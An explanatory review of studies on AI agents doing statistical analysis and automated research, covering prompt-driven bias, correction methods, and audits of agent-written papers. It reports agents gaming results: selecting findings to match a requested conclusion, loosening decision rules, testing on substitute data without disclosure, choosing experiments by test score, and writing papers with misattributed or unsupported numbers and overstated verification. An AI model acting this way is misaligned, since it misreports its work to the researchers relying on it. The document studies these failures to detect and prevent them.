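Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts on a corrected version of the data. They got much the same result with Sonnet 4.6: 13 of 18 agents with the anti-immigration prompt reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 with the pro-immigration prompt reported a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. Since all three models were given the same prompts and data, the difference must come from the models.

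Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had already found little effect in June with two other agents, Claude Code on Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5. They ran each agent 20 times on the immigration question with a neutral prompt, and 20 times with an opening sentence that gave it a strong anti-immigration belief. The belief changed which countries and models the agents used, but the average estimate stayed almost the same. That average covers every model in a run, so it could miss an agent selecting among its results at the end. Such selection would probably have shown up in the agents' verdicts, but these changed only slightly, with supportive runs rising from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex.

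With the neutral prompt, both agents did well compared with the human teams. One judged the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs and the other in 3 of 20, close to the rate among the teams (8 of 72). On most outcomes the agents' estimates were similar to the teams', and Claude Code tried about three times as many statistical models per run as a typical team. But both agents could search the web and may have found earlier work on the question.

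It is less clear how much beliefs affect human analysts' conclusions. According to Bertran and colleagues, the original reports of the red-card and immigration projects found no strong association between analysts' prior beliefs and their results. The 42-team gap comes from a later reanalysis of the immigration project by Borjas and Breznau.

### Asking for a result still works

Bertran and colleagues compared a stated belief with an outright request. They ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets: the red-card data, a trial of AI tools for programmers and a US election survey. The agents used four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Each prompt specified the quantity to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree just by measuring different things. Their estimates on the election survey still ranged from negative to positive.

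Five versions of the prompt ranged from scepticism about the hypothesis to a demand for the strongest possible evidence for it, with the words "I DONT CARE HOW". The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset. Telling the agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The choice of model also changed the results when the prompt was the same. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected 57% of runs with the most demanding prompt and 23% with the neutral one. Removing the rejected runs reduced the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them.

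Alizadeh and colleagues found that a request can change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. They told both agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. Claude Code then concluded in favor of the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that chance could explain.

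The change was mostly in how the agent drew a conclusion from its estimates. With the neutral prompt, 11 of 20 plans stated a decision rule in advance, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to be significantly negative. None of those 11 runs supported the hypothesis. With the confirmatory prompt, 12 plans had no rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agent avoided rules rather than softening them, but their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Even if all 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis, at least six of the eight with a rule must have supported it too. The number of plans with strict counting rules fell from six to two, and in three runs the agent plainly loosened its criterion.

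Codex responded differently to the pressure, so one agent's response is evidently a poor predictor of another's. Its supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5, and it stated a decision rule in three plans, up from none. It did use either-or rules more often, under which a significant result for either the stock or the flow would be enough.

People's estimates also only partly predict their conclusions. Across the 73 human teams, the share of supportive test results explained about a third of the variation in written conclusions. None of those teams received a confirmatory instruction, so there is no human figure to compare with the jump from 2 to 18.

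A prompt can also bias the result without naming an answer. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome, then asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. The analyses themselves were sound. When the researchers ran the agents' programs on new data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about what a valid test should give. The false findings arose because the agents used the same data to choose an analysis and to test it.

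Opus, Sonnet and Sol adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run. But the agents never submitted the adjusted p-value as their finding, and only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave it at the start.

### How unusual is the reported analysis?

If agents can run a hundred analyses for under $2, they can also show how a published result compares with the results of other plausible analyses. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, which in its simplest form is the share of plausible analysis paths that give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If a paper reports a large positive effect, and five of 200 plausible analyses of the same data find an effect at least that large, the m-value is 5/200, or 0.025. If the paper could equally have reported a large negative effect, the two-sided version doubles this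 to 0.05.

A p-value accounts for variation in the data under a fixed analysis, so a result can have a tiny p-value and still depend on an unusual analysis. An m-value concerns how the result varies when the same data are analyzed in different ways.

Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. They give agents opposing and neutral viewpoints, log every model the agents try, discard those that fail review, and count how many of the rest produce results at least as extreme as the published claim. For the immigration question, 4,392 models passed review, and the procedure cost about $100. The middle 95% of results ranged from strongly significant negative effects to significant positive ones.

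Miao and colleagues then placed 897 analyses by the human teams in this distribution. If people had picked at random from it, 5% of their analyses would have had a two-sided m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5% overall and 40% among the statistically significant analyses. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people and agents prefer different methods, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried.

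The count depends on which analyses are included. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views would make an extreme negative result look more ordinary, without any change to the data or the result. Balaji and colleagues object that the agents varied their analyses along a preset list of seven choices, which can miss decisions that nobody thought to include. An m-value also doesn't measure quality, because an unusual analysis may be the only one that handles the data properly, and thousands of ordinary ones may share the same flaw.

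### Replaying the agent on other data

Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value itself, using the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can repeat a study with no memory of the first attempt. Their method estimates how strongly the agent's choice of analysis depends on getting a good result:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis with its p-value.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's finished code on each.
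3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into those where this analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally, and those where it looks worse.
4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, analyses each subsample from the beginning. The researcher counts how often it picks the same analysis.

The corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by a selection multiplier, λ:

λ = P(agent picks this analysis | it looks at least this favourable) / P(agent picks this analysis)

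If the agent would choose the analysis regardless of the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. In one test, a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for the "most compelling finding" on welfare support. The model tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, which had a p-value of 0.0123. In the replays, it picked that analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. That makes λ about 2.4 and the corrected p-value about 0.03, which is still significant.

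The same finding had an m-value of 0.23, so it was unremarkable among the analyses that agents tried. The agent had ignored the client's politics but still preferred a significant result, and this preference showed up in the replay but not in the m-value.

For GPT-6-Luna, the correction brought false findings down to about the level that a valid test should have:

| True effect of the treatment | Agent's own p-value is significant | Significant after correction | Test chosen in advance |
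|---|---|---|---|
| None, simulated trials | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| None, data from three real studies | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| 6.2 percentage points, simulated | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| 9.6 percentage points, simulated | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The corrected test misses real effects that a test chosen in advance would have found. Correcting one p-value also takes hundreds of agent runs. The 5.1% in the table required 640 replays for each finding.

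The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The researcher must write the prompt before seeing the data and not change it afterward, because the replays can't reproduce a person who reads the first results and asks for something else. The agent must describe its analysis accurately, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "Trust your agent". It must favor good results about as strongly on small samples as on the full data. It must also return to the same analysis in enough replays to produce an estimate, and in 19 of 99 simulated trials it never did. The method doesn't yet cover time series or other data without independent units, and it can't correct an analysis that was wrong to begin with.

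A standard adjustment for multiple tests would take less computation, but it needs a list of tests fixed before anyone sees the data. An agent counts the tests it ran, and that number depends on what it found along the way. On data from a famous minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses, and adjusting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

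### Committing before the answer exists

Preregistration is the older defence against analytic flexibility. Researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data, so they can't tune the analysis to the results. But if a language model produces the data, for example by labelling documents, a researcher can privately try many prompts and then preregister the one that gave the result they wanted.

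Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers commit to a model that nobody can use yet. They settle the procedure using current models, register it along with precise criteria for which future models are eligible, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether a false effect found with one model carries over to the next, using two labelling tasks with known answers. One was to find AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. The other was to judge from food diaries which of two days had fewer calories, where the second day should be lower about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not do so on the next in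 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered experiment, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model failed to do so on the first eligible new one. The threshold for a false effect was low, at three percentage points, and roughly a quarter of the false effects still carried over.

The protocol suits studies where the model is the measuring instrument. It offers less protection when an agent analyses an existing dataset, because the same regression gives the same p-value whichever model runs it. In that case the researcher has to commit to an analysis before the agent sees the data, or let the agent explore one part of the data and test its finding on the rest. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that either would work, but object that both remove the flexibility that makes agents useful.

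Letting the agent write its own plan is not enough. In the experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues, all the agents wrote a plan before they started. In every run with the neutral prompt, Claude Code ran more models than it had planned, on average 2.6 times as many. With the confirmatory prompt, most of its plans did not specify what result would count against the hypothesis.

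## How do mistakes enter experiments that agents run in software?

Most of the analyses of the immigration data were defensible, even when their conclusions differed. An agent can also make clear mistakes, such as testing on the wrong data, building something other than what it had planned, or getting a wrong number without noticing. Ordinary research problems are poorly suited to studying such mistakes, because the model's training data may include the datasets and the published scores.

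Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, avoided this problem by inventing a task. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place", determines whether to accept or reject the row. The agent has to devise a method that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the researchers controlled the rule, the data and the labels, they could change one thing at a time and see how the agent's choices changed.

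Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems that turn a research task into a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They looked for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), data leakage, reporting only flattering metrics, and post-hoc selection by test score. They found no peeking at test data and no deliberate misuse of metrics, although the abstract could be read as saying that the systems fell into all four pitfalls. They did find other problems while looking. Both systems are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents make these mistakes.

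### Arbitrary benchmarks and metrics

For the benchmark test, the researchers made 20 datasets ranging from easy to extremely hard, gave them meaningless names and shuffled their order. Each came with a "best score so far", which was higher for the easier datasets. The systems had to choose four.

Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list, whatever they were. The AI Scientist named its datasets in 350 of 1,000 research plans, and 47% of its choices were from the easiest of five levels. When the researchers removed the best scores from the prompt, that share fell to 18%, close to the 20% expected if choices were spread evenly across the levels. The system chose before running any experiments, so it can't have been picking datasets on which its own method had done well. The high scores influenced its choices for some other reason,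 but the resulting paper would still test its method mostly on easy problems.

For the metric test, the prompt defined two equally valid versions of accuracy. One gave extra weight to rows with many shapes, and the other to rows with many colours. The researchers then corrupted some test labels so that one version gave a lower score. An agent that picked metrics to make its results look good would report only the higher score.

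Agent Laboratory reported only the shape version in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, including the ten where it was the lower of the two. When the prompt listed the colour version first, it usually reported both. In three runs it left out the colour version when that was the lower one, which could be selective reporting, but three runs are weak evidence. The AI Scientist used neither version in 16 of its 40 runs, reporting other measures such as its training loss instead. The choices look arbitrary rather than self-serving, but they can still leave readers without the measure the prompt requested.

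### Perfect scores on the wrong data

To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. When 20% of the labels are wrong, even a method that has learned the rule perfectly scores only 80%. A score well above that suggests the method has seen the test labels.

The AI Scientist scored 100% in three of 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth, where the highest legitimate score was 70% or 80%. The researchers found that in five runs, including these four, the system had generated its own data or used only part of the data it was given. This caused the high scores, although they look like the result of leakage. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and the reason recorded in the logs for one of them was faster training or prototyping. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes didn't either.

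A perfect score on substitute data is as meaningless as one an agent gets by looking at the test labels. Hiding the labels prevents an agent from looking at them but not from testing on substitute data, so someone other than the agent has to run the final evaluation on the intended data.

Leakage does happen in other kinds of task. Lu and colleagues list it among the common faults of The AI Scientist, which sometimes wrote code that let a language model see the text it was supposed to predict. The model then gets an excellent score, but the score doesn't measure how well it can predict. Lu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

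### Choosing the winner by its test score

Luo and colleagues found the clearest bias in how the systems selected experiments. Both systems run several experiments and use a scoring step to decide which one to develop or report, and that step had access to the test scores.

From each of 20 projects, the researchers took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score now had the worst test score, and left everything else alone. A selector that ignored test scores would make the same choices as before. Each figure below comes from 200 trials:

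| System | Test scores | Chose the best candidate on validation | Chose the worst candidate on validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist | Original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist | Reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

A simple calculation shows how much this kind of selection can inflate a result. Suppose an agent tries ten methods, each of which is right 70% of the time, and tests them on 1,000 items. By chance, each score will differ from 70% by a typical amount (one standard deviation) of

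√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points.

If the methods make their errors independently, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. That is 1.54 × 1.45 ≈ 2.2 points, so the agent reports about 72.2% for a method that is no better than the other nine.

Testing the winner on a fresh test set removes the excess. The winner came first because it was lucky on the original 1,000 items, and that luck doesn't carry over to new ones. Its expected score is 70% again. Any single score may still be a little above or below that, but it is no longer biased upward. The agent must use the fresh set only once, because choosing again by the new scores would inflate the winner's score again.

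Trying 100 methods instead of ten raises the excess to about 3.6 points, while using 10,000 test items with ten methods cuts it to 0.7. Real methods often fail on the same difficult items, which also reduces the excess. If the methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the excess for ten methods on 1,000 items is about 1.6 points.

Developers can select whole papers in the same way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many generated papers for peer review and announce only the acceptances. If each paper independently had a 20% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance. Readers will find it hard to interpret an announced acceptance unless they know how many papers the developer submitted.

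### When the agent builds something else

Besides replacing a dataset, an agent can depart from a plan by replacing the method it was supposed to test. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to produce machine learning papers with little human help. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the studies, and Claude Code wrote and ran the code. Three attempts failed. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The paper passed the organisers' code audit.

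One of the failed projects concerned world models, networks that predict what will happen after an action. The project aimed to combine a world model that can represent chance events with a search through possible futures, and to train the two together. The agent's code was so slow that it completed less than 1% of the training steps in an hour, and it hit the cloud service's time limits. Claude Code treated the slowness as a bug, dropped the search, and switched to a standard method called actor-critic, which it described as "vastly more efficient".

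The new code kept the name of the original method but left out the search, which was what the study was mainly meant to test. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, a gradual move from the planned method to something simpler and more familiar when the work gets difficult. Each simplification solves an immediate problem, such as a timeout or a mismatch in array sizes, but no error message appears when the code stops testing the hypothesis.

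In this case, the agent that evaluated the results noticed, and called the name "a misnomer". It also found that the experiment couldn't have answered the question anyway, because both the new method and the baseline avoided every catastrophe in the simple game chosen for the test.

In another project, on cooperation in the card game Hanabi, the agent departed from the plan before the experiment ran. It was asked for a complete implementation in a single file but wrote a bare prototype, which it described as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton". It also kept returning to an outdated Hanabi library, even after being told to use a different one, because it blamed unrelated errors on the replacement.

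Trehan and Chopra count six recurring failures. Besides drift, agents fell back on tools familiar from their training data, lost track of earlier decisions, declared success too early, lacked practical knowledge of the field and designed weak experiments.

The agents declared success too early because the evaluating agent tended to read the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs, and the summaries emphasised whatever looked positive. In one case, the agents went on to test a hypothesis although the baseline performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison with it meaningless. Even in the successful project, degenerate output went unnoticed until a person stepped in.

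The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them optimistic about results, but they didn't test this. They recommend evaluating the raw data and checking code before running it. They have no controlled comparison of how much either measure helps, and they can't tell how common the failures are from four projects with older models. Misleading claims can also survive into the finished paper, depending on how the agent writes it up.

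### Stopping before the question has an answer

Kirgis and colleagues tested newer agents with far more resources. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and asked an agent to answer them without seeing the papers. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission, a method the study calls shadow evaluation.

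The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas closely resembled those of the original authors. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had selected by hand or generated, then presented the negative results as substantial findings, although the experiments were too small to support such conclusions.

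Unlike the agents in Trehan and Chopra's study, these agents were warned repeatedly that their work was poor. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get reviews from other AI systems, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, never fundamentally changed direction after that, and finished with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent.

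The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, had almost all the same problems, so the problems aren't specific to one model.

### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

The upscaling error in The AI Scientist's diffusion paper produced no error message. Statistical mistakes can also occur without one, because almost any test will return a p-value whether or not it suits the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark that tests agents for such mistakes with 425 tasks based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. An agent gets a question and a dataset but no instructions on which statistical test to use. Its p-value and conclusion have to match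 those of a reference analysis that the researchers ran and experts checked.

In one task, an agent had to determine whether tumours with more mutations also contain a higher proportion of cancer cells. The dataset includes a few extreme values. A linear regression, which fits a straight line, shows a highly significant association that depends on those values. A Spearman test, which uses only the rank order of the values and so limits the influence of extreme ones, shows no significant association. GPT-5.4 identified the outliers but still ran the linear regression and reported a discovery.

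*DISCERN* (2026) tested eight agents on 203 life-science tasks, some with deliberately damaged data, and found that agents could recognise a limitation without taking it into account in the analysis or the conclusion. A log that mentions outliers therefore doesn't prove that the agent dealt with them.

Agents can learn to do better. Miao and colleagues trained a small open model on synthetic problems with known answers, rewarding it mainly for getting the p-value right. It outperformed GPT-5.4 on P-Bench, and its single-attempt success rate was 21% higher in relative terms than that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong open model. The same team built both the model and the benchmark, which compares each answer with one reference analysis and so can penalise a different but defensible choice. The outlier example is more clear-cut because the whole discovery depended on a handful of points.

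### How small errors add up

Long experiments give an agent many chances to make such a mistake. If a study has 50 steps that all have to be right, and each one succeeds 99% of the time, the probability that all of them succeed is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, about 39% of its 50-step studies will contain at least one error. To get all 50 steps right in 95% of studies, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

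The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, and neither assumption is quite true. Agents repair much of the code that crashes, so the 1% should include only errors that go unnoticed. If a check after each step caught and fixed nine out of ten errors, the chance of an error-free study would rise from 61% to 95%. Some of the remaining errors also do not affect the conclusion.

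Errors also tend to cluster. In another of Trehan and Chopra's failed projects, one mistake in building the baseline led the agent to simplify the experiment repeatedly instead of finding the cause. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more studies with no errors, but the affected studies can go badly wrong. An early wrong answer is especially harmful because every later step can use it correctly and still produce a false result.

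### The drug question with an extra word

In September 2026, Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, described a chemistry agent that had to find out whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile system. The example is probably one that Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, had documented two years earlier, since the question is the same. Their agent used GPT-4o and had 29 chemistry tools. It went wrong in a series of small steps:

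1. The question gave the molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes a chemical structure as a line of text. The agent passed it to a tool that predicts side effects, but put the label "SMILES:" in front.
2. The tool couldn't read the label as part of a molecule and returned the error "Invalid SMILES".
3. The agent concluded that the structure itself was at fault. It tried to clean it up with a second tool, but made the same mistake and got another error.
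4. It then turned to a general-purpose AI tool. Instead of the exact structure, it gave a loose description of two chemical features, which could fit many substances.
5. The tool replied with general advice about possible toxicity and recommended monitoring the liver.
6. The agent took this as evidence about the original molecule and answered yes. The correct answer was no.

Removing one word would have fixed the first step. By the fourth step, the agent was asking a different question, and it used the reply as evidence. Someone who saw only the answer and the toxicity advice would have no reason to suspect a formatting error.

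This mistake occurred on a benchmark question, and its type was rare. Over 99% of the agent's 102 errors on specialised chemistry tasks came from tools that failed or gave wrong information, and only about one came from a badly formatted input. In a real drug programme, an answer like this could determine which molecules a team tests next, and a false warning might end work on a good candidate without anyone returning to the original question.

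Other chemistry agents carry early mistakes forward. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that predicted the wrong product of a reaction and then tried to calculate that product's properties. When it ran into trouble, it repeated similar calculations instead of reconsidering the product. The paper promotes a rival type of agent, so its example doesn't show how common the problem is.

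When an agent moves data between chemistry programs, it can change a molecule without noticing. The programs use different formats, and *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that converting between them can lose information about how the atoms are arranged in space. Two molecules that differ only in that arrangement can behave differently as drugs, and checking the chemical formula won't tell them apart. In *Crucible* (2026), a test of 14 models on chemistry research tasks, the most common error at the analysis stage was finding the right formula but the wrong isomer, a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement.

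Specialised agents were still giving tools wrong inputs in November 2026. *DrugCoding* (2026) compared three of them on a drug-discovery benchmark and found that wrong inputs were the only cause of two of the eight failures by its own agent, four of 13 by Claude Science and eight of 15 by Rosalind Workbench.

Ordinary software can catch many of these errors before they spread. The system in *PRAXIS* (2026) looks up each drug in a chemical database and checks that its name, database number and structure match. Without this check, ten of 30 drug identifiers would have gone on to later steps with the wrong molecule or a doubtful spatial arrangement. The system also found 13 chemistry errors and repaired all of them by searching the database for the drug's name. This check wouldn't have helped the agent with the liver question after it replaced the structure with a description, because there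 was no longer a specific molecule to look up.

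## Does the agent's paper describe what it actually did?

An agent can report a flawed experiment accurately or a sound one inaccurately, and someone who reads only the paper can't tell which has happened. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 135 papers and kept the code and logs behind each one. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's work, then compared each paper with that record and failed 114 of them on integrity.

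### Fifteen studies that nobody had published

Ten scientists, most of them current or former researchers at US national laboratories, set the tasks. For each of 15 papers they had written, they proposed a follow-up study that, as far as they knew, nobody had published, and listed what it would have to achieve to succeed. One scientist wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another wanted a method that reconstructs functions from fewer measurements than two existing methods need.

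Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' answers into task descriptions and lists of criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits. Before starting, the agents could read every criterion the judge would apply.

Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and could search the web. For six of the tasks it also had eight H200 chips. There was no time limit. When an agent stopped, the scaffold restarted it with a prompt to review its work, for up to five rounds. At the end it had to hand in a paper, the code and the logs.

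A paper had to meet three conditions. Integrity meant it contained no fabricated or unverifiable claims, so every number had to trace back to a log. Completeness meant the agent had handed in everything the task required, such as a plan written before the evaluation and a training log for each seed. Sufficiency meant the work met the scientist's own conditions for success.

No paper met all three criteria of completeness, sufficiency and integrity, because none was sufficient. Only one, by GPT-6-Astra, was complete, and it also passed on integrity. Inadequate files or records, a problem in 128 papers, explain only part of this result, since 83 also missed the scientific targets.

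The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 papers. In 85 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it hadn't. Only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the agent had computed them.

Many of the mismatches are small. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) went through the judge's written reasons. In one paper, the agent claimed 400 passes through the training data, but its logs show 320. In another, it claimed ten seeds but had run nine. A third paper described part of a model that the final simulation never used.

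### One failed criterion fails a paper

Lee and colleagues' main results use strict grading, in which a single failed criterion fails the paper. There is a good reason for this, since a paper with one invented result is untrustworthy even if everything else in it is correct. But strict grading also makes a pass unlikely for an agent that is right most of the time. The judge applied 2,376 integrity criteria to the 135 papers, or nearly 18 per paper. If an agent met each one 90% of the time, and its failures were independent, the share of its papers that met all 18 would be

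0.9^18 ≈ 0.15.

Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of its integrity criteria and received a pass on 4 of 15 papers (27%). This is somewhat higher than the calculated rate because its failures clustered in certain papers.

Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser rule, where a paper passes if it meets at least 90% of the 18 criteria. A paper can therefore fail one criterion but not two.

| Agent (15 papers each) | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% rule | Completeness, 90% rule | Sufficiency, 90% rule |
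|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The looser rule raises the number of integrity passes from 21 to 31, all from the same three agents. The other six agents met only 54% to 67% of their integrity criteria, so they fail under either rule. The strict rule therefore hides how close the best agents came to passing, but it doesn't explain why most papers failed.

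Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found no link between running time and integrity among papers by the same agent. Across all agents, papers that passed on integrity took a median of 2.3 hours and papers that failed took 9.2, but only because the best agents are also fast. They warn that some of the gap between agents may come from the scaffolds, because the routine that checked whether an agent had finished broke down much more often for some of the Claude agents than for others.

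### Checks that miss the problem

To find out why the papers fell short, Lee and colleagues examined the traces of 64 runs for three weaknesses they had chosen in advance. Claude Opus 5 proposed the labels, and three of the researchers reviewed each one. They agreed on 156 of the 192 and settled the rest by discussion. The agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 runs, failed to go back and fix a known problem in 34, and narrowed the task without permission in 21.

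Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical kernel at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, and gave it the launch script's list of experiments instead of the original plan. Every later review relied on this program, which reported "41/41" runs complete although four planned experiments had never started.

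Claude Opus 4.8 announced that its paper was "verified end to end", but its checks had mostly counted formatting errors and searched for leftover placeholder text. An agent can run dozens of checks like these without comparing the paper with the experiment. More than 500 steps after this announcement, Claude noticed that a table listed 17 features where the method used 27, and corrected the table.

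Failing to go back helps explain why no paper satisfied the scientists, but it can't explain an integrity failure when the agent reports its results honestly. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol developed a new way to model the forces between atoms, and found that the new method did worse than the existing one on the full dataset and on all three additional materials. After many attempts to improve it, the agent stopped and wrote a paper that acknowledged these shortcomings.

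According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also answered criticism with caveats, and they ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

Narrowing the task can put wrong information into a paper even when the agent has a reason for it. In a quantum computing task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to run its method on two hardware layouts. It skipped one layout for the two most computationally demanding benchmarks, arguing that the results would be identical to those of another run. Its script for producing the paper's numbers then used that run's results for the missing ones. The agent recorded this decision in its log, and the argument may well be right, since it had held on two less demanding benchmarks. But a reader would assume the copied numbers were measured.

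Lee and colleagues write that the audit spans all nine agents, but their list of audited runs includes none by the two newest, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Of the seven agents listed, GPT-5.6-Sol avoided lenient checking in six of its 12 runs. The other six agents checked too leniently in all 52 of their runs.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Fabrication means reporting a number the agent never obtained or an experiment it never ran. Misattribution means reporting a real number as if it came from a different experiment, metric or run. Suppose an agent trains a new method with three seeds and records errors of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.29, which average 0.27. The old method averages 0.30.

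| What the agent writes about the new method | What its files contain | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of 0.27 over three seeds | The same | None |
| Average error of 0.24 over three seeds | 0.24 is the result of one seed | Misattribution |
| Average error of 0.21 over three seeds | No run or calculation gave 0.21 | Fabrication |
| Average error of 0.27 over five seeds | Only three runs took place | Fabrication of two runs |

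The true improvement is 10%, so the misattributed 20% and the invented 30% both mislead the reader, but the two errors have different causes. An agent can misattribute a number by picking the wrong entry from thousands with similar names. It invents one when the paper needs a number that doesn't exist.

Misattribution and fabrication also need different remedies. To prevent misattribution, an agent can save each result under a descriptive name and have a program copy it into the paper. The program must also select the right run, which Claude Opus 4.8's script did not. Copying can't prevent fabrication, because there is no result to copy. Instead, the agent needs permission to leave a result blank, and someone has to compare the paper with a list of the runs that took place. Searching the files for each reported number might expose the invented 0.21, but it would wrongly confirm the 0.24.

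Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were the results the agent said they were, 47 appeared in the files only as something else, and six didn't appear at all. The sample included extra numbers that an automatic check had already traced. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were real numbers attached to the wrong result.

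One agent gave 0.045 as its method's error, but the matching entry was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another credited its new method with the baseline's score of 0.9992. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily fabricated, because an agent may have taken them from earlier literature or calculated them without saving the result.

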